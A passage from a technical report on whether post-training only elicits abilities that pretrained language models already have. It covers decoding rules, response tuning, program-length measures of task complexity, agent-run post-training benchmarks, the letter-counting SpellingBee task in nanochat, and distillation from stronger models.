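- **Fixed changes to 15 tokens.** "I" gets −5 and "should" −6, because base models tended to use these words in mistaken refusals. The angle bracket gets −4, which discourages the model from copying the template's markers. Tokens for lists and headings, the line break and the exclamation mark get +1.
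- **Repetition.** Any token already in the answer gets −1.5, which cuts its probability to less than a quarter.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, against 2.4% without them. Removing the stopping rule lowered the win rate most, to 10.4%, compared with 14.3% without the repetition rule and 16.3% without the fixed changes. The stopping rule depends only on the answer's length, but it multiplies the base model's own probability of ending, so an answer is most likely to end where the base model already gave an ending some chance. In ordinary SFT, the model instead learns where to stop from the examples.

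The rules contain no information about any particular question, so whatever was relevant in the answers came from the base model. The answers were still mediocre. They lost about three comparisons in four, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that only one of the three printed in the paper is really good. Hewitt and colleagues also adjusted the weights by hand on 56 practice instructions, so a little information about good answers did go into the program.

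### What the shortcuts leave out

The three experiments make it hard to maintain that a 7-billion-parameter model needs post-training to learn what a question is. But they mostly measure how good an answer looks to a judge, and on arithmetic the shortcuts come nowhere near full post-training. Chen and colleagues tested several versions of Llama-2 on GSM8K:

| Version | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
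|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Base model after SFT on LIMA | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Base model with a new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Meta's chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% |

The output layer is the network's last layer, and it converts the internal state into scores for the next token. Chen and colleagues trained a change to this layer alone to imitate the chat model. This recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's gain on GSM8K, so the base model's existing internal states were enough for over half of the gain. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to reasoning and the use of context, which the last layer can't supply. That is plausible, but accuracy alone can't show whether the rest is a new ability or one that takes more training to elicit.

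### Repeats on a small model

The smallest models in published tests of URIAL and the three rules seem to have 7 billion parameters. There is only slight evidence of how model size affects LIMA. Zhou and colleagues could tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, but found training more stable with at least 2,000.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tested response tuning on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, using answers from LIMA and two larger datasets. People judged the models' responses to 805 instructions. They accepted 1% of the untuned 2-billion-parameter model's responses, and an average of 84% after response tuning and 90% after ordinary SFT. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 6%, 90% and 97%.

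An and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at handling instructions without having trained on them. The smaller model gave fewer acceptable responses, but this was also true after ordinary SFT. Leaving the instructions out of training (response tuning) lowered the smaller model's rate of acceptable responses by 6 points and the larger model's by 7, so on this measure it worked about as well at both sizes. In direct comparisons with ordinary SFT, response tuning did slightly better at the larger size, winning 37.6% of the time at 2 billion parameters and 40.0% at 9 billion. Google also pretrained the larger model on four times as many tokens, so even this difference may not be due to size.

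Tuning raised the small model's rate of acceptable responses from 1% to more than 80%, but slightly reduced most of the abilities that the benchmarks measure. The model's average over six benchmarks fell from 51.0% to between 47.1% and 48.4%, with or without the instructions. Its score on GSM8K, with eight solved examples in the prompt, fell from 28.7% to between 19.2% and 24.6%.

Refusals were harder to obtain this way. An and colleagues mixed 500 refusals of unsafe requests into 1,000 ordinary answers and again left out the requests. The 2-billion-parameter model then refused an average of 49% of unsafe test requests, compared with 82% when the training data included the requests. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 75% and 88%. They report that the gap largely disappears in larger models, but Mistral-7B refused only 43% after response tuning and 82% with the requests included.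 The results also depended heavily on which ordinary answers were used. Adding the 500 refusals to LIMA's answers raised the small model's refusal rate only from 24% to 25%. Adding them to answers from Dolly, a set written by people, raised it from 36% to 76%.

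## How much information post-training adds

LIMA used a thousand examples, URIAL used a prompt of 1,011 tokens, and the three hand-written rules used no training. These have no common unit, so it is hard to say which adds least to a model. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) use bits as the common unit. They turn each way of adapting a model into a computer program and count the program's bits.

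### The shortest program that reaches a score

A task, in their definition, has a set of inputs with their probabilities and a rule for scoring answers. For GSM8K the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of a task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

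C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of GSM8K on its own would have to contain everything needed to read English and plan a calculation, so it would presumably be very long. It could be much shorter if it had free use of a language model's weights θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two lengths is the information about the task that the model already contains. If a task took 10 million bits from scratch and 5,000 with the model, the model would contain 9,995,000 bits of information about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks need a long program from scratch but only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short the program must be, so they plot the score against the length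 and don't set a threshold.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, but any program that works gives an upper bound on the complexity. If a 5,000-bit program gets 70% of problems right, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits. Finding a good program that doesn't use a model is much harder, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues have no estimate of C(T_δ). Their results cover only how much information it takes to adapt a given model.

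### Prompts, training data and adapters as programs

Each program is a short Python script plus a file of data or weights. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. The scripts take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, so most of the difference in length usually comes from the file.

For a prompt, the file holds the text compressed by arithmetic coding, which uses the model's own predictions. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. A prompt of a given length therefore takes fewer bits when the model predicts it well.

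Training examples become a program in a similar way. The script decompresses the examples one batch at a time, trains the model on each batch, and then answers the test questions. For GSM8K, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used MetaMath, an extended version of the training set with 395,000 worked problems. They put the size of the whole set at about 3 × 10⁷ bits (under 4 megabytes), or about 76 bits per problem.

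The file can also hold trained weights. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, keeps a model's weight matrices fixed and adds to each one the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, the thinnest pair has 4,000 trainable numbers instead of 4 million and takes up 64,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The longest programs replace every weight in the model.

Program length counts only the finished program, however much work went into finding it. An adapter trained on all 395,000 problems is still a short program if the adapter is small. This makes sense for measuring how much has to change in the model, but it makes program length a poor guide to how much data a developer needs.

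Without help, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of only 4,358 bits raised the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and if this one was, its script took 3,704 bits and the prompt about 650. Training on selected examples worked best at medium program lengths, and adapters worked best at the longest.

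### SmolLM3 before and after post-training

The one small model in the study is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same methods on its pretrained and post-trained checkpoints. Their second test, IFEval, has instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding commas. These are the best scores they reached with any program:

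| Test | Pretrained checkpoint | Post-trained checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.4% | 82.8% |
| IFEval | 49.6% | 70.5% |

The checkpoints differed even more in how long a program they needed to approach their best scores. With a 100,000-bit program, the pretrained model was still far below its best, whereas the post-trained model gained very little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach high scores that pretraining has already made possible. Pretraining seems indispensable, because a randomly initialised 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 put through the same procedures never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%.

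The drop in program length is weaker evidence for elicitation than it looks, because program length doesn't count the weights, which post-training changes. If a developer taught a model an entirely new skill in post-training, the program needed to use that skill would become just as short. What the pretrained checkpoint could do with a short program is better evidence. On GSM8K, none of the methods tested, including retraining every weight, took the pretrained SmolLM3 beyond 58.4%.

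That leaves 24 points unexplained, and some of them could have come from training between the pretrained checkpoint and post-training. The checkpoint comes from the end of the first pretraining stage, after 8 trillion tokens. Hugging Face then trained the model on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training, which used 37.5 billion unique tokens.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Because the post-trained models had already been trained on these kinds of question, a program had less to supply. To separate out this effect, the researchers repeated the comparison on English-to-French translation (FLORES-200) and on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and explains why. They plot these results but don't discuss them, so the drop in program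 length is best documented on the kinds of task the post-trained models had been trained on.

### Fifty billion bits against five million

The pretrained SmolLM3 levels off on GSM8K at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes), compared with about 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 megabytes) for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. This ten-thousandfold difference suggests that the smaller model was much further from being able to do the task and needed far more information added. That would fit the finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that larger models improve faster with more examples.

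The larger number is not very informative about the model, though. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the program that reached SmolLM3's best score was evidently a complete set of new weights. Those weights came from training on a dataset that fits in about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that contained the dataset and repeated exactly the same training would rebuild them at less than a thousandth of the length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the same argument against a study that compressed fine-tuning to one bit per weight. They consider that wasteful because the training data take up less room. Their own programs that contained the training data didn't match SmolLM3's best score, perhaps because those programs used higher learning rates than the runs that retrained the whole model.

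With that correction, the gap between the two models would be about sixfold, and even this could disappear, because both figures are upper bounds. Olmo 3 needs at most 5 × 10⁶ bits, but showing that SmolLM3 needs more than that would require ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to do so. The two models also level off at different scores and had different pretraining data. Running the same methods on several sizes from one model family would give better evidence about size, but still only upper bounds.

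### Power laws and the output layer

Zhou and colleagues inferred from their hypothesis that a rather small set of examples should be enough. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

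P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6, whether starting from 100 examples or 1,000. Such a curve has no point at which a small set of examples is enough, though it must flatten eventually because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The curves for different models did not cross, so the better base model stayed ahead at every amount of data.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a task can need few bits to reach one score and many more to reach a higher one, which is why their definition includes the score. Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, but reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, nearly 300 times as many. Much longer programs barely improved on that. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The hypothesis they defend is weaker than the original, though, because it no longer predicts that a few examples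 are enough to reach a model's best score.

Like the fall in reasoning errors, the power law is consistent with the model either learning something new or using a method it already had more reliably. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, total errors in maths tracked reasoning errors slightly more closely (r² = 0.98) than formatting errors (r² = 0.93), but the comparison included only four versions of the model, so this small difference is weak evidence.

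Chen and colleagues drew the line between superficial and deep knowledge by location. They counted as superficial whatever their change to Llama-2's output layer could supply. With the change, the scores for the next token are

(W + ΔW) · h

where h is the base model's internal state, W its original output layer and ΔW the change. Besides 58% of the chat model's gain on GSM8K, this recovered 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, and eliminated toxic and unsafe answers in their tests. It matched the chat model almost perfectly over the first ten or so tokens of an answer and less well later on. In the pastry problem, the altered model set out the three costs correctly but still got the first digit of the total wrong.

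Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the strong objection that superficial changes need not all be in the last layer. On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, they found other programs that were both shorter and more accurate than output-layer tuning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an internal state of 4,096 numbers, an output layer has about 410 million weights, or 6.6 billion bits. A small adapter spread through the network can change how the model combines the numbers in a problem while adding far less information. The part of GSM8K that output-layer tuning failed to recover may therefore still be easy to elicit.

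### Ten hours against the developers' own post-training

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) limits computing time instead of bits. An AI agent, which is a language model that can run code and search the web, has ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise a base model's score on one benchmark. The agent can use any data and method, but it may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The study uses seven benchmarks and four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

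In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of Python programming. The base model solved none of the 20 problems it tried. Claude began training it on 203,178 examples and ran out of time, then cut the set to 20,000, and the model scored 28.7%. With 30,000 examples and less than an hour left, the model reached 37.3%.

Agents have since improved a lot. Their best average score rose from 23.2% in the March 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* to 27.9% in the conference version. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, in which several agents running on GLM-5.2 plan and compare experiments. The table compares that system's ten-hour runs with the developers' own post-trained models. The scores for base models with solved examples in the prompt come from Rank and colleagues.

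| Benchmark | Base model | Base with solved examples | Ten-hour run | Developers' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 20.4% | 45.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 31.5% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
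| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' models improve least on the base models.

The first column understates what the base models can do, because Rank and colleagues put the questions in a chat template. On GPQA, where guessing would get 25%, the base models scored 8.5%. Prompting them with solved examples and no template gives a fairer baseline, which no agent consistently beat in March. Measured from that baseline, the ten-hour runs achieved about 63% of the developers' improvement on average, ranging from 26% on AIME (competition maths) to 80% on GSM8K (school arithmetic).

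Function calling is an exception, since solved examples hardly helped and ten hours of training gave better results than the developers' own post-training. The test requires a call with exactly the right form and values, which favours a model trained only for that task. The comparison is uneven because the developers' model also had to chat, write code and decline requests, though their post-training can take thousands of GPU hours.

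A five-hour version of the benchmark uses three of the base models and four of the tests. It scores each run on a scale where 0 is the base model's result and 100 is the developers' result. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 62.9 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It also reports that agents sometimes left the base model's stop-token settings unchanged, so the finished model failed to stop at the end of its answer.

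For SmolLM3, *TrainExplorer* reports GSM8K scores of 21.1% for the base model, 75.0% after a run by GPT-5.6 Sol and 82.2% for Hugging Face's own post-trained model. The 75.0% is much higher than the 58.4% that Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from the first-stage checkpoint. The later pretraining stages of the released base model probably helped, but the agent may also have found better training data, and the two tests used different prompts. The run was limited to ten hours, but a model can learn a lot of information in that time, and the agent can download examples written by much stronger models. A high score therefore does not prove elicitation.

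### What a set of rewards can carry

The rise from 23.2% to 39.0% with the same four base models fits Nathan Lambert's Formula 1 analogy. His example in Interconnects comes from his own work on OLMoE, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Its average score rose from 35 to 48 with most of the pretraining unchanged. Lambert rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, partly because harder skills keep improving with more data. He also makes this objection in a textbook, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer it as they answer Raghavendra and colleagues. If "superficial" means only that a short program is enough, Lambert's view is close to theirs.

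Lambert's strongest evidence for elicitation is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can do more for maths than supervised training on millions of examples. The number of prompts understates what the model receives, however, because it answers each one many times and gets a reward every time. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit. The RL run on Minder's one-billion-parameter model had 467 steps of 256 rewards, so the rewards carried at most

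467 × 256 = 119,552 bits

or about 15 kilobytes. The true figure must be lower, because a reward carries a full bit only when right and wrong are equally likely. At a success rate of 1.74%, the model's test score before RL, the average is 0.13 bits per reward, and at the final 16.83% it is 0.65. The rewards also can't tell the model more than the answer key contains. If each answer takes ten bits, enough for any whole number up to 1,023, the key to the 7,472 problems in the run comes to about 75,000 bits.

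The prompts carry information too. At 60 tokens per question and 3 bits per token, the questions take about 1.3 million bits in total, eleven times the limit for the rewards. Minder's model had already trained on these questions, with worked solutions, in SFT, but in a run on unfamiliar problems the prompts could matter more than the rewards. The model's own answers add nothing to the count, because a program with the same random seed could regenerate them. The prompts, the rewards, the seed and the training script would be enough to rebuild the RL model from the SFT model.

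These are limits on what training could have put into the model, and the model may have absorbed much less. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure of the amount absorbed. It is the number of bits needed to encode the training examples one after another while the model learns from them, minus the number the finished model would need for the same examples. If the totals were 10,000 and 7,000, the model would have absorbed 3,000 bits of predictive information. The paper uses toy models to work out when this quantity indicates elicitation and when it indicates teaching.

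At 20 bits per fact, the rewards could convey fewer than 6,000 facts within the limit of fifteen kilobytes. Procedures can take much less space than that, and a Python program for long division fits into a few hundred bytes. A model could therefore learn to divide from a small amount of information, so the small number of bits doesn't show that it already knew how before training.

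## Installing a new skill by worked examples

Counting letters takes an even shorter procedure than long division, just one expression in Python, yet chat models became known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". In 2025 Karpathy wrote a guide to teaching nanochat to count letters, as an example of adding an ability to a small model. The training task, SpellingBee, is now part of the nanochat code. A program writes all the example answers, so anyone can see exactly what the model learns from.

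### Why letters are hard to count

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. In Karpathy's example, the word "pollocks" reaches the model as two tokens. To count the o's, the model has to recover the eight letters from those tokens, compare each one with "o" and keep a count.

Researchers disagree about which of these steps causes the trouble. Notes in the SpellingBee code, reproduced on the documentation page *Task Implementations*, attribute it to spelling, because the model has to learn which characters make up each token. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) attributes it to counting, because most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word. In *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), splitting words into single-character tokens did not improve the models' performance and sometimes made it worse.

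These two results are weaker evidence against the spelling explanation than they seem. Four of the six different letters in "pollocks" occur once, so a model that knows nothing about spelling and always answers 1 would be wrong only about the o and the l. Splitting a word into characters also gives a model an input unlike most of what it saw in pretraining. Karpathy's examples train both spelling and counting, so the case for them doesn't depend on whether the spelling explanation is right.

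### The example answer, line by line

If the question is how many o's there are in "pollocks", the answer begins by restating the task, with the word and the letter in quotation marks. The quotation marks force a token boundary between the word and the space before it. A tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word that follows, so without the quotation marks, "pollocks" in the middle of a sentence and "pollocks" at the start of a line can be different tokens, and the model would have to learn the spelling of both.

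The next step is to spell the word: "pollocks:p,o,l,l,o,c,k,s". Without the commas, the tokenizer would merge the letters back into larger pieces. The model then goes through the letters one at a time:

```
1:p
2:o hit! count=1
3:l
4:l
5:o hit! count=2
6:c
7:k
8:s
```

On each line, the model copies the next letter from the spelled-out word and compares it with the target letter. If they match, it adds one to the last count it wrote. It then gives the total, 2, and writes that it will double-check this in Python. It writes 'pollocks'.count('o') as a tool call, and nanochat's engine inserts the result. The model then writes the final answer after four hash signs, as in GSM8K.

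A small model gains from this long answer because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. The 1.38-billion-parameter model in *nanochat-d24* has 24. To answer "2" immediately, it would have to finish the spelling, the comparisons and the count within those 24 layers. In the long answer, each token requires only a small step. The result of that step becomes part of the text, and the next token starts again at the first layer. Generating an answer of 100 tokens takes 100 passes through the model, or 2,400 layers in sequence.

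Working out a word's spelling may use up much of a single pass through the model. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the first layer, does not fully encode its letters, especially those after the first. The models it studied rebuilt the spelling in their middle and later layers, which leaves few layers for comparing and counting the letters. Once the model has written the letters out, they are available from the first layer on.

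### The spelling drill and the staged check

Spelling is the only step that requires information from outside the conversation. The counting loop is the same for every word, but the model has to learn the spelling of each token separately. A second task, SimpleSpelling, drills spelling alone by giving the model a word and having it write out the letters separated by commas. The SFT data for *nanochat-d24* included 200,000 of these drills and 80,000 counting examples, together about a quarter of its conversations.

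Measured in bits, as in the previous section, spelling makes up most of the skill. If each of the 32,768 tokens in the vocabulary had five letters, at 4.7 bits per letter, the full table of spellings would take about 770,000 bits, or just under 100 kilobytes. A program for the counting loop fits in a few hundred bytes. Repeating a rare task more often in the training data may also help a smaller model learn it, according to a study by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere, reported in The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss*.

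The counting questions vary in wording so that the model doesn't tie the procedure to one phrase. They include "How many times does r appear in strawberry" and equivalents in Spanish, Chinese, Korean, French, German and Japanese. The working in the answer is always in English.

Karpathy says in his guide that the double check is staged, because the examples contain no mistakes. The manual count and the Python result always agree, so the examples never show what to do when they differ. In his code notes, he suggests adding small errors in a later version so that the model can learn to recover, and says that RL might teach it to rely on one method over the other.

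The Python call also makes the test scores harder to interpret. A model can copy the word and the letter from the question into the expression, let Python count, and give the right answer even if it misspelled the word earlier. The score therefore measures the model and Python together. Scoring the model's own count separately would be easy, since the model writes it down before the Python call.

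### Scores from three model cards

The available scores are self-reported by individual developers who trained nanochat models, and each comes from a single run. The *nanochat training report* describes a 561-million-parameter model trained on AMD hardware, and Yates's *WillyGPT* describes a 1.68-billion-parameter model. Yates's list of SFT data doesn't mention the spelling tasks, but the model could hardly have scored as it did without them. The table gives accuracy on SpellingBee.

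| Model card | Parameters | Base | After SFT | After RL on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nanochat training report* | 561 million | – | 98.4% | – |
| *nanochat-d24* | 1.38 billion | 0.0% | 79.7% | 87.1% |
| *WillyGPT* | 1.68 billion | – | 99.6% | 18.4% |

The smallest model had already reached 96.9% in midtraining, so the task doesn't need a billion parameters. All the scores are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test of 256 questions. If so, RL raised the number of right answers from 204 to 223 in *nanochat-d24* and cut it from 255 to 47 in *WillyGPT*. The gain is small enough that another run might not repeat it, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

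### A skill that seemed to disappear

Yates found that the model could still spell despite the fall in accuracy. In a check of spelling alone, it got 23 of 24 words right both before and after RL. But at the position where the answer should come, the probability of the stop token rose from 0.000 to 0.999, so the model often ended its turn without answering. When Yates blocked the stop token for roughly the first 80 tokens, accuracy returned to about 95% with no change to the weights.

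The model's other scores fit this explanation. HumanEval, which depends on when the model stops, fell from 15.2% to 9.2%, while MMLU and the two ARC tests, which don't, changed by less than a point. Yates attributes about half of the HumanEval drop to how the test extracts code and the rest to real damage, because the model had begun to repeat itself. Yates had first suspected a group of parameters called "smear", which RL had changed most in relative terms, but an experiment that varied the size of that change ruled them out.

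RL on GSM8K could easily have this side effect. The model answers only maths problems during training, so it loses no reward if the same update makes it stop too early on spelling questions. Minder's model may have broken off its reply after "The sum is 23 + 58 =" because the calculator was missing, but the finding suggests that RL may also have made the stop token too probable at that point. Comparing the token's probability there before and after RL would help show whether it did.

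It is unclear why *nanochat-d24* improved. Both models gained 6.3 points on GSM8K, so a larger gain in maths doesn't explain *WillyGPT*'s greater loss on spelling. But the RL runs differed in several ways. The published version of *nanochat-d24* comes from step 300, which its developer chose because it had the best pass@4, while Yates published step 466, the last step in Minder's run. *nanochat-d24* also used a learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) that fell along a cosine curve, because training broke down after step 400 with a straight-line schedule.

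Another difference is that *nanochat-d24* still got about 52 SpellingBee questions wrong after SFT, while *WillyGPT* had only one wrong answer left to correct. Some of *nanochat-d24*'s errors may have been in the tool call or the layout of the final answer, which training on GSM8K also exercises. The two models also had different pretraining data, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

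Yates's result looks odd beside research on forgetting, which has generally found that models lose less of their earlier ability in RL than in SFT. *RL's Razor* (2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) both report this. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found the same for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on science questions, although the model also learned the new task more slowly with RL. But these papers compare two methods, and a method that causes less forgetting on average can still badly damage one skill. In *WillyGPT*, SpellingBee alone accounts for nearly all of the 13.4-point fall in ChatCORE, which averages six tests in this version.

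The training settings are a plausible cause. *RL's Razor* trained dozens of models with different settings because the trade-off between learning and forgetting depends on them. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that SFT causes far less forgetting than earlier work had reported if developers choose the settings with retention in mind, and that choosing them only for the gain on the new task can cause severe forgetting. It studied SFT and a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, so it is unclear whether the same applies to outcome RL.

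### Was the ability new?

The base score of 0.0% for *nanochat-d24* shows very little because the chat template was unfamiliar to the base model. A fairer test would use plain-text prompts like those in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), such as "The number of o's in pollocks is", where the next token should be the count. This would show whether the base model can count letters in a single step. A second prompt could contain a few solved examples in Karpathy's layout, to show whether the model can carry out the procedure after seeing it.

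With repeated sampling, the spelled-out word is a much better check than the final number, which is easy to guess. A model is very unlikely to produce eight letters in the right order by luck.

Nanochat had probably learned some of the spelling in pretraining. Itzhak and Levy, in *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2022), found that the embeddings of two early models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, each held enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary accurately. Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues, in *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, describe pretrained models as struggling with spelling but still picking up some knowledge of characters. But a model cannot always use the information that researchers can extract from it. The drill may have taught nanochat the spelling of many tokens, and for others only how to write down the spelling it already had.

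The counting loop is the better candidate for a new procedure. A base model can probably copy a letter, tell whether two letters match and add one to a small number, but it is unlikely to have read much text that does all three in a row for every letter of a word. In Qu's terms, the model may have been capable of each step without ever producing the whole solution. Letter counting therefore seems closer to a new capability than anything in the earlier sections, but it would not meet this report's definition if the base model could do it after seeing a few solved examples.

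None of the three model cards gives results on words absent from training. With 280,000 spelling and counting examples, the training data may include many of the test words. Even a new word may consist of tokens the model has already practised, so the hardest test would use words containing tokens left out of the training examples. To succeed on those words, the model would have to rely on spelling knowledge from pretraining.

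The cards also have no other letter tasks. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses nine, including naming the letter at a given position and giving a word's length. It also has versions of its counting tasks in which the word alone gives no clue to the answer. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* concludes that success at spelling doesn't carry over to reversing a word or inserting a letter, and that models have to learn explicitly how to use their knowledge of characters for each. This gives reason to expect poor results from nanochat on letter tasks outside its training data. Longer words would be a further test, much like addition with longer numbers. If nanochat could reverse words without having trained on reversal, the drill would have taught it spelling in a form it can use elsewhere, whereas if it could only count, the 280,000 examples would have taught it a much narrower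 skill.

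## Training a small model on a stronger model's answers

A program could write Karpathy's letter-counting examples because the procedure is short and fully known. Nobody can write such a program for competition mathematics or legal advice, so developers often have a stronger model write the example answers. Training a smaller model on those answers is called distillation, and the two models are called the teacher and the student. In 2023, distillation seemed to give students little more than a chatbot's style. In 2025, it produced a 1.5-billion-parameter model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on competition maths.

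### Copies of ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained base models to imitate ChatGPT, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. They varied the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, drawn mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

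On tests with fixed answers, the copies did no better than their base models, and more training data didn't help. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT itself scored 31%.

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22% | 27% |

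The copies did learn ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's answers and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. In one example, the best copy answered a question about two reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was entirely wrong. Crowd workers who don't know the subject can easily miss such errors.

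The falls in the table may overstate how much the training harmed the model. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected words exactly, and a model trained on conversations is likely to reply in sentences. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational data and the tests. The gain in the last row may also be partly due to format. ChatGPT had to keep those answers to a few words, and 6,000 questions are unlikely to have covered most of the facts in the test.

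Larger base models, by contrast, raised both the ratings and the test scores. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that developers of open models gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. But they used size as their measure of a better base model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better pretraining from that of more parameters.

### Eight hundred thousand worked answers

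The Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation on a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its teacher, R1, is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. The smallest student started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Alibaba's base model for mathematics. DeepSeek trained it by SFT alone, with two or three passes through about 800,000 examples from maths, programming, science, logic and general conversation. The examples average about 5,400 tokens each and total 4.3 billion. That is nearly 30 times the size of Gudibande and colleagues' largest training set, and more than half the number of tokens used to pretrain Minder's one-billion-parameter model.

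The student solved 83.9% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and 28.9% of the much harder AIME 2024. GPT-4o solved 74.6% and 9.3%. Outside maths, the student was well behind GPT-4o. On graduate-level science questions it scored 33.8% against GPT-4o's 49.9%, and on programming problems 16.9% against 32.9%.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same starting model scored 62.6% on MATH-500 before training and 74.8% after outcome RL alone. Distillation therefore added about 21 points and RL about 12. But both gains depend on the baseline, and *GFT* (2026) reports only 46.5% for the same starting model on a test from the MATH collection. A difference that large probably comes mostly from how each team prompted the model and read its answers.

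The two methods also used very different training data. Kim and colleagues' RL used 7,500 problems and the model's own attempts, while DeepSeek trained its student on a far larger set of answers from a far larger model. DeepSeek itself compared the two methods only at 32 billion parameters, where the distilled model solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 and a model trained with RL for over 10,000 steps solved 47.0%.

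### What a long solution teaches

One of DeepSeek's published training examples asks for the only positive integer n that makes a certain minimum a whole number. The answer is 12. If the example contained just the question and this answer, SFT would only make "12" more probable after that question. As in letter counting, the model would have no written steps to build on, and memorising the answer would reduce the loss just as much as working it out.

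The full example first derives a formula for the minimum, √(n⁴ + 289). It calls this whole number m, so that m² − n⁴ = 289, and rewrites the equation as

(m − n²)(m + n²) = 289

The factor pairs of 289 are 1 × 289 and 17 × 17. In the working, the second pair is rejected because it would make n zero. The first gives n = 12, and putting 12 back into the formula gives 145, which is a whole number.

The model learns from this working what to write after a difference of two squares, and how to go through the factor pairs and discard those that don't fit. Each step is much easier to predict than the final answer would be from the question alone, and the same steps are useful in many other problems.

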